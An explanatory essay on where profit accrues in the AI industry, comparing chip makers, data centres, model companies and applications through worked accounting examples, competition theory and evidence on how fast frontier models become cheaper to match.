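# Why applications and data centres, rather than the models between them, may earn the profits in AI

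## The layers of an AI product and how to tell which one makes money

An AI product such as a chatbot, a coding agent or a legal research tool depends on several layers of business. One company designs the chips, another manufactures them, a third owns the data centres where they run, a fourth trains the model, and a fifth writes the software that the user opens. Since about 2023, investors and researchers have argued over which layers will keep the profit. One influential answer is that good models are becoming easier to make, so competition will push their price down towards the cost of running them, and the profit will go to the companies that own the applications and the data centres. Judging that answer requires distinguishing the layers and defining "profit" carefully, because the same company can rank first on one measure of success and last on another.

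### The layers

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The next layer is data centres, buildings with power and cooling whose owners, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out the machines inside. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Both sell compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models.

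The model layer is the business of training AI models and selling access to them, as Anthropic does with its Claude models and OpenAI with its GPT models. Writers often call the model that an application uses its "base model", though in machine learning the phrase also means a model before its final training.

The application is the top layer, the product that a person or company uses and pays for. The harness is the software between the application and the model. It gives the model context and tools, runs its actions in a loop and checks the results. The program that drives OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a harness. A research service that a law firm subscribes to is an application with a harness inside it.

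AI companies often work in more than one layer. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract business links from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, though the data leave out private deals and are densest around the 36 developers. They prefer "network" to "chain" because one firm often plays several parts. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells models and runs a chatbot. Money can also travel in a circle, when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. The overlap between layers can make it hard to tell which one is profitable, because a single company's published accounts may combine two or three of them.

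### One request, from the user to the chip

Suppose a lawyer asks the research service whether any court has excused a late delivery because a port was closed. The harness combines the question with its standing instructions, some passages from the client's file and a list of the tools the model may use. The combined message has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. The harness sends the message to the model company, whose software passes it to a server in a rented data centre. The GPUs there compute a reply one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text, and model companies usually charge by the token. Running a finished model like this is called inference, as opposed to training.

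The model's reply is often a request to search a database of cases rather than an answer. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends all of it back to the model, perhaps many times, before it checks the citations and shows the lawyer a page of prose. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to a computer, with the model as the processor, the context window as the main memory and the harness (which the paper calls the "agent runtime") as the operating system.

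Money travels the other way, and the terms change at each step. The law firm pays the research service a flat monthly fee, while the service pays the model company by the token. If a lawyer asks ten times as many questions, the service's costs rise but its revenue doesn't. The model company pays the cloud for machine time, often under a contract that lasts years. The cloud buys its chips outright in advance, so it still owns them if lawyers stop asking questions.

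### Measures of profit

Value creation is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and the cost of the resources used to make it. Value capture is the share of that difference that a seller keeps as profit. If the research service saves the lawyer work worth 100 dollars a month and the lawyer pays 20 for it, the lawyer keeps 80 dollars of benefit. The sellers at every layer divide the other 20, and most of it covers their costs. A price war can move value from sellers to users without making the product less useful, so an industry can create a lot of value and still earn little profit.

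Company accounts measure capture in stages. Revenue is the money that comes in from customers. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving those customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit is what remains after the company has also paid for research, sales staff and administration, and after it has charged itself for the wear on its equipment (depreciation). Return on invested capital relates that profit to the money that owners and lenders have put in:

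return on invested capital = yearly operating profit after tax ÷ capital invested

An investor compares this return with the cost of capital, the return the same money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. A business that earns exactly its cost of capital pays its backers fairly but makes no profit beyond that.

A layer can take in a lot of money but keep little of it if most goes to suppliers. In *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) estimated that application companies spent 20 to 40 percent of their revenue on running and adapting models, and that model companies spent about half of theirs on cloud services. From this they guessed that 10 to 20 percent of all revenue in generative AI went to cloud providers. They called these "very rough numbers", and the estimates date from the first weeks of the boom, but the pattern of payments matters more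 here than the exact figures.

In an invented example, a customer pays an application 20 dollars a month, the application pays the model company 8, and the model company pays the cloud 5. The cloud spends 1 dollar on electricity and staff to run the machines. These four figures determine the gross profits. Everything below the gross profit line in the table is a further assumption, and the table ignores tax.

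| Dollars per customer per month | Application | Model company | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Direct cost of serving the customer | 8.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| **Gross profit** | **12.00** | **3.00** | **4.00** |
| Gross margin | 60% | 37.5% | 80% |
| Training new models | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Wear on chips and buildings | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Sales, engineering, administration | 11.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
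| **Operating profit** | **0.50** | **−1.00** | **1.00** |
| Capital invested per customer | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Return on that capital per year | 30% | negative | 10% |

The revenue row adds up to 33 dollars, though the customer paid only 20, because the same dollar counts as revenue each time it changes hands. Totals of "AI revenue" across layers are inflated in the same way.

The application has by far the largest gross profit, followed by the cloud and then the model company. The cloud has the largest operating profit, because the application spends nearly all of its gross profit on salespeople and engineers. The model company loses money because it must keep training new models to have something to sell. The application is ahead again on return on capital. It earns 6 dollars a year on 20 dollars of capital, or 30 percent, while the cloud earns 12 dollars on 120 dollars of chips and buildings,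 or 10 percent. If investors require 10 percent, the cloud has the largest operating profit of the three but earns them no more than they could have made elsewhere.

The results depend most on two of these assumptions, how long the chips last and how many customers the model company has. The 2 dollars of monthly wear come from spreading 120 dollars over five years. If the chips last only four years, the monthly charge rises to 2.50 dollars and the cloud's return halves to 5 percent. If they last three, the cloud makes a loss. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, so doubling the model company's customers cuts the training charge from 3 dollars each to 1.50 and turns a loss of 1 dollar into a profit of 50 cents. Inference costs per customer do not fall in this way, because each new customer needs more machine time.

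Gross margin is a poor way to compare layers because it depends on which costs are counted as direct. The cloud's 80 percent margin leaves out depreciation on its chips. Counting that depreciation as a direct cost lowers the margin to 40 percent, even though cash flow stays the same.

The chip designer appears in the table only as part of the cloud's 120 dollars. If 72 of those dollars are for chips, that works out to 1.20 dollars a month over five years, but the designer receives all 72 at the start, and the cloud bears the risk that the customers leave.

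### Figures that mislead

News about AI companies mostly uses other figures. The most common is run-rate or annualised revenue, which takes the sales of a recent period, often a month, and projects them over a year, without counting costs. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate in May 2026 at 47 billion dollars, or about 3.9 billion a month. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company recorded revenue of 16.3 billion in the first half of the year, an average of 2.7 billion a month. Both figures can be right, since sales were growing fast. A run rate is a fair guide to the present size of a business that grows steadily, but a bad one when the period is unusual. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in December 2026, just after the Cyber Monday sales, OpenAI's finance chief gave the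 run rate of advertising in ChatGPT as 3 billion dollars, up from 2 billion before the holidays.

A second difficulty is that model companies may account in different ways for access sold through the cloud companies' online stores. Suppose a customer spends 100 dollars there, the cloud company keeps 20, and running the model costs 50. The model company may book the sale gross, recording 100 dollars of revenue and a 20 dollar expense, or net, recording 80 dollars of revenue. It has 30 dollars left either way, but its gross margin is 37.5 percent under net booking. Under gross booking, it is 30 percent if the cloud company's cut counts as a direct cost and 50 percent if it counts as a selling expense.

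The choice between booking sales gross or net depends on whether the company is the principal, which controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivery, or an agent. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Anthropic books such sales gross, according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 (Collins, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026). OpenAI books some of them net.

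The choice between gross and net booking can change reported revenue a lot. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was 50 billion dollars by its own method and about 70 billion once it had "grossed up" the figure to match Anthropic's. Net booking would cut Anthropic's figure by only 6 to 10 percent, a person familiar with its finances told Axios. That estimate comes from a single unnamed source, but if it is right, accounting explains only part of the difference in size between the two companies.

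Share prices are an imperfect guide to which layer makes money. Investors have every reason to work out who will profit, but prices reflect expected future profit, so a company can report excellent profits and see its shares fall because investors had hoped for more. On 8 October 2026, news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was 50 billion dollars, lower than investors had thought, reached the market. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5 percent that day, CoreWeave 8 percent and Nvidia 2.9 percent. The market had opened lower before the report, so the report doesn't explain all of the fall. The gap that alarmed investors came from two ways of counting the same sales, not from a drop in what customers paid OpenAI. Technology futures rebounded the next day, according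 to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). Share prices also cover whole companies, so Microsoft's or Google's price combines cloud, models and applications with businesses that have little to do with AI.

Even the net profit or loss in audited accounts needs careful reading. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's net loss of about 80 billion dollars for the first half of 2026 arose because its stock had gained value, so it had to revalue notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow over the same months was positive.

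### Where the debate began

The essay by Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado, published on 19 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, framed the question by sorting the industry into applications, models and infrastructure and asking where the value would go. All three worked at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so had a stake in the answer. They found that infrastructure companies had taken most of the money so far, and that Nvidia was probably the biggest winner. Applications were growing fast, but many had trouble keeping users and standing out from rivals that relied on similar models. Their gross margins were sometimes as high as 90 percent but more often as low as 50 to 60 percent. Most model companies had little revenue, even though the market would not have existed without them.

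Bornstein and colleagues were much less sure about the future. They saw no "systemic moats" at any layer. A moat, a term from the investor Warren Buffett, is a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors. Applications were similar because they used similar models, models were similar because they were trained on similar data, and the clouds all rented out the same GPUs. Elsewhere in the essay they called infrastructure durable and "seemingly defensible", which is hard to reconcile with this view. They did so partly because they expected the chip shortage to end one day and did not know how that would affect cloud prices. Two of the three reviewed the market again in May 2024 in *Open Models and Maturation* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and Harris, 2024) and still found it very fluid.

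The other founding text is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Two months earlier, someone had leaked LLaMA, a capable language model from Meta, and volunteers had begun to improve it very quickly. They used low-rank adaptation, a method that stores the changes to a model in a far smaller set of numbers, which brought the cost of an update down to around 100 dollars. Sernau concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold its lead. His evidence was mostly comparisons in which people or another model judged chatbot replies, and he called one of these evaluations "suspect". Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion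 and that they disagreed with it.

The models Sernau compared are all long obsolete, and the a16z essay describes a market in which OpenAI's main product was a few weeks old. People who later argued for applications and data centres still drew on both. They accepted Sernau's claim that model companies have no lasting advantage but left out the doubts Bornstein and colleagues had about the layers on either side of the models.

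## The argument step by step and the economics behind it

The case for applications and data centres has five premises, though people who make it rarely write them all down:

- (1) Capable models are getting easier to make, so several companies can offer models that are nearly equal.
- (2) Customers can switch between these models easily, so competition pushes the price down towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more batch of tokens.
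- (3) When competition strips the profit out of one layer, the profit moves to neighbouring layers that stay scarce.
- (4a) The harness and the relationship with the customer are scarce, and application companies own both.
- (4b) Compute is scarce, and the owners of chips and data centres control it.

"Scarce" here means that rivals cannot soon supply more of a thing or a good copy of it. Models are very useful, but according to premise 1 they are not scarce.

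Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only that model companies will earn low profits. A price war could pass the whole benefit to customers, and then no one else in the industry would earn more. Premise 3 introduces the other sellers, who benefit only if 4a or 4b is true. Premises 4a and 4b are independent. Someone who thinks that chips will stay scarce for a decade, but that any competent team can copy a harness, would expect only data centres to profit.

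Grogan (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, claiming that open-weight models have reached the frontier, inference costs are approaching zero, and application companies are displacing the model companies whose product they consume. Two months later, however, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) judged in *AI Value Capture* that open-weight models were still noticeably worse at real knowledge work. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research to investors and was then spending on Claude at a rate of up to 11 million dollars a year. The argument doesn't need claims as strong as Grogan's, because Premise 1 can hold even with a clear leader, as long as enough customers find the runners-up good enough.

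### How far prices fall

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how competition between just two sellers can eliminate profit. If they offer identical goods, and each can set its own price and supply the whole market, they will undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because one would expect two sellers to do nearly as well as one.

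Suppose two companies have each spent 10 billion dollars training a model, and each pays 1 dollar in machine time for every million tokens it supplies. Over the models' useful life, buyers want 10 quadrillion tokens at a price of 1 dollar per million, and 1 quadrillion fewer for each dollar added to the price. A quadrillion is a billion million, so a margin of 1 dollar per million tokens earns 1 billion dollars on each quadrillion sold.

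If the models are identical and both companies charge 5 dollars per million tokens, they split sales of 6 quadrillion tokens. Each earns 4 dollars per million above the cost of machine time, or 12 billion in total, which repays the 10 billion spent on training and leaves 2 billion. But either company could cut its price to 4.90, take the whole market of 6.1 quadrillion tokens and earn almost 24 billion. The other would then sell nothing, so it cuts to 4.80, and neither has a reason to stop until the price is about 1 dollar. At that price, sales only cover the cost of machine time, and each company has lost its 10 billion. The training cost doesn't slow the fall in price, because it is already spent, and a sale at 1.10 is still better than no sale.

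A company that foresaw this result would not train a second, equal model, and the first company would then have the market to itself. So premise 1 holds only if companies expect to pull ahead or have some other reason to spend the money.

Sellers can usually escape Bertrand's result easily. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur, both at Princeton, accept this but argue that selling inference comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. At least three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see this. New training methods spread fast, so the companies' costs are similar. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas many railways had local monopolies. If the leaders tried to hold prices up together, makers of slightly weaker models would undercut them. Routing software also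 lets customers switch suppliers easily. Narayanan and Kapur call the result the "commodity trap". They expect AI to create enormous value but doubt that companies selling only inference can keep much of it.

The benchmarks are the weakest support for this, because two models can score the same on tests and still perform differently in real work. Bertrand's model also covers only a single round of pricing, as Narayanan and Kapur note. Companies that compete month after month may learn not to start a price war, since each knows the other will cut prices in response. Whether that restraint lasts depends a lot on whether weaker models are good enough to win customers at lower prices.

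Now suppose one model is better, and every buyer values a million of its tokens at 3 dollars more than a million of the rival's. The rival cannot charge less than 1 dollar without losing money on each sale, so the leader can charge almost 4 dollars and still win every customer. It earns about 3 dollars per million tokens and must sell about 3.3 quadrillion tokens to repay the cost of training. That is a third of the 10 quadrillion that buyers want, so if the demand arrives evenly over eighteen months, the lead has to last six months. The rival sells nothing during that time. Once it catches up, the price drops to 1 dollar, and the old leader needs a new model to charge more again.

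The new model will probably cost more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold every year since 2016. At that rate the new model would cost 24 billion dollars. With the same advantage of 3 dollars per million tokens, its developer would have to sell 8 quadrillion tokens to recover that cost before the advantage disappears. Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that the companies cannot stop training new models and collect their profits.

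Garicano, an economist, and his co-author also argue that open-weight models limit what the leading model makers can charge. They compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model priced at 1.15 dollars per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 25 dollars. There is a limit, but in this example it is MiniMax's price plus the extra value buyers get from Claude. If customers pay more than twenty times as much for Claude, either they see a very large difference or the list prices are misleading.

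List prices are misleading. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.7 costs an average of 0.99 dollars per million tokens when used by agents, although its list prices are 5 dollars for input and 25 for output. The average is low because their own agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write, and over 90 percent of that input is text the servers have already processed and stored, which costs only 0.50 dollars per million tokens. They also estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference is above 70 percent. If that margin applies to this model, Anthropic keeps about 0.70 dollars per million tokens and would need to sell about 14 quadrillion tokens to repay a training run of 10 billion dollars.

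The argument so far assumes that either company could serve every customer. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth objected that real sellers often cannot, and limited capacity changes the result. Suppose each company has machines for only 3 quadrillion tokens. The price rises to 5 dollars, where buyers want the 6 quadrillion available. Neither company gains by cutting its price, since it has no more tokens to sell. Each earns 12 billion dollars and repays its training costs, even though the models are identical. If one model is worth 3 dollars more, the prices settle at 5 and 8 dollars.

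| | Price per million tokens | Tokens sold (quadrillions) | Earned above marginal cost (billions) | Left after training (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models, enough machines | 1 | 5 each | 0 | −10 each |
| One better model, enough machines | leader 4, rival 1 | leader 10, rival 0 | leader 30, rival 0 | leader 20, rival −10 |
| Identical models, too few machines | 5 | 3 each | 12 each | 2 each |
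| One better model, too few machines | leader 8, rival 5 | 3 each | leader 21, rival 12 | leader 11, rival 2 |

The rows with a better model depend on its lead lasting as long as the models are in use. The rows with too few machines depend just as much on the shortage lasting. If each company builds enough machines to supply all 10 quadrillion tokens by itself, identical models sell for 1 dollar again.

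The model companies may not keep the extra money in a shortage either. The example assumes that machine time costs them 1 dollar per million tokens, which is true only if they own the machines or signed a long contract before the shortage began. If they rent by the month, they bid against each other until the machines for a million tokens cost 5 dollars, and the cloud companies collect the whole 24 billion. A company with a better model can outbid its rival for every machine, pay 5 dollars, charge 8 and keep 3. In theory, then, a shortage enriches whoever controls the machines, and a model company that rents them keeps only the extra amount customers will pay for its better model.

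### Why the profit might move to the neighbours

Premise 3 draws on three older ideas about business, which don't all point the same way.

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist Teece asked why companies so often lose the profit from their inventions to others. An invention almost always needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as a factory, a sales network or a repair service, before it can earn money. If patents or secrecy protect the invention, the inventor has time to acquire these assets, but if imitators can copy it, the profit depends on who controls the assets. Some assets are generic, meaning they suit many products and are easy to get. A factory for running shoes is mostly generic. Other assets are specialised, like the repair shops that Mazda's rotary engine needed. If anyone can copy the invention and one company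 has an airtight monopoly over a specialised asset, that company could conceivably take all the profit.

Teece's framework supports premise 4a fairly well. The methods for training models spread easily, while a legal research service that holds a firm's files and has fitted its checks to the way the lawyers work owns a specialised asset. The framework supports 4b less well. Many suppliers rent out GPUs, and the same GPU can run almost any model, so compute is close to what Teece calls a generic asset, which he assumes companies can get more of without much risk. But he allows that an asset in fixed supply becomes a bottleneck, and that its owner can extract profits from everyone else. On this view, 4b holds for as long as the supply of chips can't catch up with demand.

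Teece's main example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, had lost the lead by 1978 and needed a rescuer in 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite EMI as a warning to AI companies, but they explain its failure differently, saying that it reinvested all its scanner revenue in staying ahead. According to Teece, hospitals needed training and servicing that General Electric and Technicare could already provide and EMI could not, and the law gave EMI's patents only limited protection. New American rules on hospital spending also shrank the market in 1977.

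If endless reinvestment ruined EMI, model companies are in the same danger no matter how good their sales teams are. But if EMI failed because it lacked certain assets, model companies can build or buy those assets. Teece advises an inventor with weak protection to do this if it has the cash and its imitators cannot do it faster.

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, explained why profit might move to a particular part of an industry. He called the idea the law of conservation of attractive profits in a book with Michael Raynor, and "conservation of modularity" in a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). While a product is not yet good enough for its customers, the best version comes from a company that designs all the parts together, because standard connections between parts reduce performance. That company also earns the profit. IBM had 70 percent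 of the early computer market and 95 percent of the profit, while its suppliers earned almost nothing.

Eventually the product improves past what most customers can use. They will then pay extra for quick delivery and a close fit to their needs rather than for better performance, which favours standard parts that anyone can put together. The assemblers all buy the same parts and cannot stand out, so the profit moves to the makers of the parts that still limit the product's performance. When IBM built its personal computer from other companies' parts, the profit went to Intel and Microsoft.

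The conservation arises because, where two layers connect, one has to adapt so that the other can be as good as possible. Programs had to fit Windows, because Microsoft could not safely change it for each of them. Anyone may alter Linux, so Google could shape it around its search engine. Christensen concluded that when one layer becomes a commodity, the layer next to it stops being one. If models are now more than good enough, they become the adaptable layer, like Linux, and the harness around them earns the profit.

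Ben Thompson starts from the same theory in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He grants that several models had long been good enough for recipes or basic medical advice, but he considers agents that work for hours without supervision a different product. He attributes the sudden usefulness of Claude Code in December 2025 to changes in its harness rather than to the Opus 4.5 model alone. If model and harness work well only when one company designs them together, then Anthropic and OpenAI are in the position of the early IBM and keep the profit. Thompson's main evidence is Microsoft, which had planned to treat models as interchangeable but then built its Copilot Cowork agent on Anthropic's technology. One product is thin evidence for a rule, but the logic is sound. Even if the harness is scarce, the model companies could be the ones that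 own it.

Where the profit goes therefore depends largely on whether models are "good enough", and Christensen's theory gives little help in judging that beforehand. A diagram in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, following Christensen and Raynor, reduces a product's qualities to a single dimension, "performance". It draws customers' needs as one line, though a model can be more than good enough for one customer and useless to another. Christensen himself had trouble with the timing. In the 2004 talk he recalled forecasting that mobile phones would become modular and that the profit would leave the handset, with companies like Motorola selling chips to a thousand assemblers in China. Today, as Thompson points out, Apple takes nearly all the profit in smartphones by designing the hardware and the software together.

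The third idea comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog Joel on Software, Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM, it deliberately kept the licence non-exclusive. Other manufacturers could then sell machines with the same system, personal computers became cheap and nearly identical, and demand for Microsoft's software grew.

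Models are a complement of chips, cloud services and applications, so companies that sell those things gain when models are cheap. Some may train a model at a loss and give it away. That would explain why anyone trains the second of two identical models. Evans similarly argues in *How will OpenAI compete?* that some of the large companies that can afford to keep competing will use their models to power other, more distinctive businesses. These companies could accept selling the models themselves at marginal cost.

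Anyone can follow the same advice. A model company gains from cheap chips and free harnesses. Spolsky mocked the computer maker Sun Microsystems for trying to make software and hardware cheap at the same time, which would leave it with nothing to charge for. He also thought some products are hard to turn into commodities. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked immediately, but he couldn't bring himself to change browsers because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. Even a free substitute for Microsoft Office takes effort to adopt. Under Premise 2, models are as easy to swap as hard drives. That seems right for a program that sends short questions to a model and reads the answers, but more doubtful for an agent with a long memory of a company's work and a set of skills written for it. Narayanan and Kapur expect model companies to build this kind of attachment.

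### Who expects profit where

These writers share most of the theory and still disagree about the result.

| | Model companies | Chips and data centres | Applications and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapur | Thin margins on inference, better ones if they move into applications | Thin margins in the long run, with exceptions | Lasting profit, because customers find it hard to leave |
| Garicano and Saa-Requejo | Huge sales, squeezed margins | High profit, above all for chip and memory makers | High profit for those who reorganise work around AI |
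| Evans | Perhaps a few survivors, with high or low margins | Little power over the products built on top | Much of the value, in products that nobody has invented yet |
| Nishball and colleagues | High and rising margins | Good profit for clouds and memory makers, while Nvidia and TSMC charge less than they could | Very large gains for users |
| Stratechery | High profit for those that also build the harness | Demand justifies the spending | Trouble for companies that counted on interchangeable models |

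Only Garicano and Saa-Requejo make the full argument, with profit at both ends and little in the middle. But their version of 4a is less favourable to application companies than those companies would like. Their top layer is "implementation", where organisations redesign their work around a model, and they think the scarce inputs there are authority, private data and the ability to overcome resistance. In one of their examples, a tax office wants to detect fraud. Current models can already do much of the analysis, but the law requires a justification for every adverse decision, and a better model doesn't change that. If they are right, part of the profit may go to a law firm that uses a research service well, and little of it to the company that sells the service.

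The writers disagree more sharply about compute. Nishball and colleagues think the industry is short of machines and will remain so for the foreseeable future. Because no single company can serve everyone, they argue, each one with a true frontier model can charge for the value of its tokens without fear of a price war. Narayanan and Kapur reply that investment and better algorithms will end the shortage, and they read the history of railways, fibre and airlines as a warning to those who build the infrastructure. They make exceptions for the large clouds, which made it costly for customers to leave, and for TSMC, which has a near-monopoly in making the most advanced chips.

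The exceptions matter, because a monopoly can outlast a shortage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo rely on both. They say that TSMC's capacity is short today and that a few suppliers, with multi-year contracts with their big customers, control the available capacity. If the shortage ends, TSMC may go on earning well while a company that rents out ordinary GPUs does not, so 4b could be true of one owner of scarce capacity and false of another. Evans argues that TSMC's monopoly on the most advanced chips gives it hardly any influence over what people build with them, and he suspects that a surviving model company would be in the same position. His point is about power, though, and TSMC earns plenty without any say over the apps on a phone.

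Narayanan and Kapur think the model companies will escape the trap by moving into applications. They expect the squeeze on inference prices to come when expensive training runs no longer produce much better models. Until then, the companies have to keep spending on what the essay calls an "upgrade treadmill". So the essay treats competition to have the better model as the present and identical models as the future. It gives no date for the change, so the forecast is hard to refute with any quarter's accounts.

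They also ask whether high sales volume could make up for thin margins. They take the 4 to 8 trillion dollars that analysts expect the industry to invest in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, assume a net margin of 5 percent, and find that paying it back within five years would take 16 to 32 trillion dollars of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's yearly output. But this calculation counts the investment twice, because a net margin is what remains after depreciation. An airline's net margin of 3 percent, for example, is what it keeps after subtracting the year's wear on its planes. If chips and buildings made up half of all costs, the industry could recover the same investment over five years, and keep a 5 percent margin on top, with revenue of about 1.7 to 3.4 trillion dollars a year, which is large but not absurd.

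Investors in the model companies are betting that prices will stay well above cost. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) calculates the annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify the valuations at which they raised money in spring 2026, $852 billion and $965 billion respectively. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year and the companies eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as free cash, they would need $1.32 trillion and $1.47 trillion. With a required return of 10 percent and a cash margin of 40 percent, they would need $347 billion and $386 billion. In the first calculation, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash that arrives after the tenth year.

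## Are good models getting easier to make?

Premise 1 is that capable models are getting easier to make, but "capable" could mean as good as the best model of a year or two ago or as good as the best model on sale today. Matching the older model can get cheaper every year while matching the current one gets more expensive, because the best models keep improving. If only the older standard is getting cheaper to match, model companies will lose the customers who are content with last year's quality but may keep the ones who need the best.

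### Matching an older model

Epoch AI defines progress in AI software as a fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Researchers usually call all of it algorithmic progress. Measuring it requires a scale of ability that works across many years. No single benchmark is enough, because new models soon score close to 100 percent on it.

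*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the two. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty would score 50 percent. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 of March 2023 has 126 points and GPT-5 of August 2025 has 150.

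To connect ability with cost, Ho and colleagues assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model's ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A better recipe reaches the same ability with less compute, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. At that rate, a result that takes 1 billion dollars of compute today would take about 167 million in a year and 28 million in two years, even if compute got no cheaper.

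The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimated yearly saving is fivefold based on the first Llama family, fourfold based on the second and twentyfold based on the third, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. After two years, the 1 billion dollar result would cost 63 million dollars at the fourfold rate and 2.5 million at the twentyfold rate. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the best recipes instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

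The formula also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion at every scale, which is probably false. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about a 6-fold advantage over the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and a 28-fold advantage at 10^17. The researchers extrapolated this to 91-fold at the scale of 2017. This may be one reason why Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in small runs. They combined the public recipes and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 operations, and measured a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model design. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or less than 2-fold a year.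 They also tested the models on fairly easy questions and left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened.

If the gains from a new method grow with scale, a small developer who reads about it will benefit less than a company that can afford a large training run.

Followers have a shortcut called distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Those answers contain much of what the strong model's developer learned through expensive trial and error. At a list price of 25 dollars per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost only 25,000 dollars. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so any saving from distillation comes on top of the sixfold figure. But a developer can only distil a model that it can query,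 and copying a model's answers is a poor way to overtake it. Distillation therefore brings followers closer to the frontier but does little to advance it.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer the most direct test, since anyone can run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points, so on this measure open-weight models are keeping up with closed ones but not catching them.

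How far open models lag depends on the kind of work. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Public tests may also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models?*, which compares them with private tests that developers cannot train for. The paper adds that some private testers ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs may have made the models look worse than they are.

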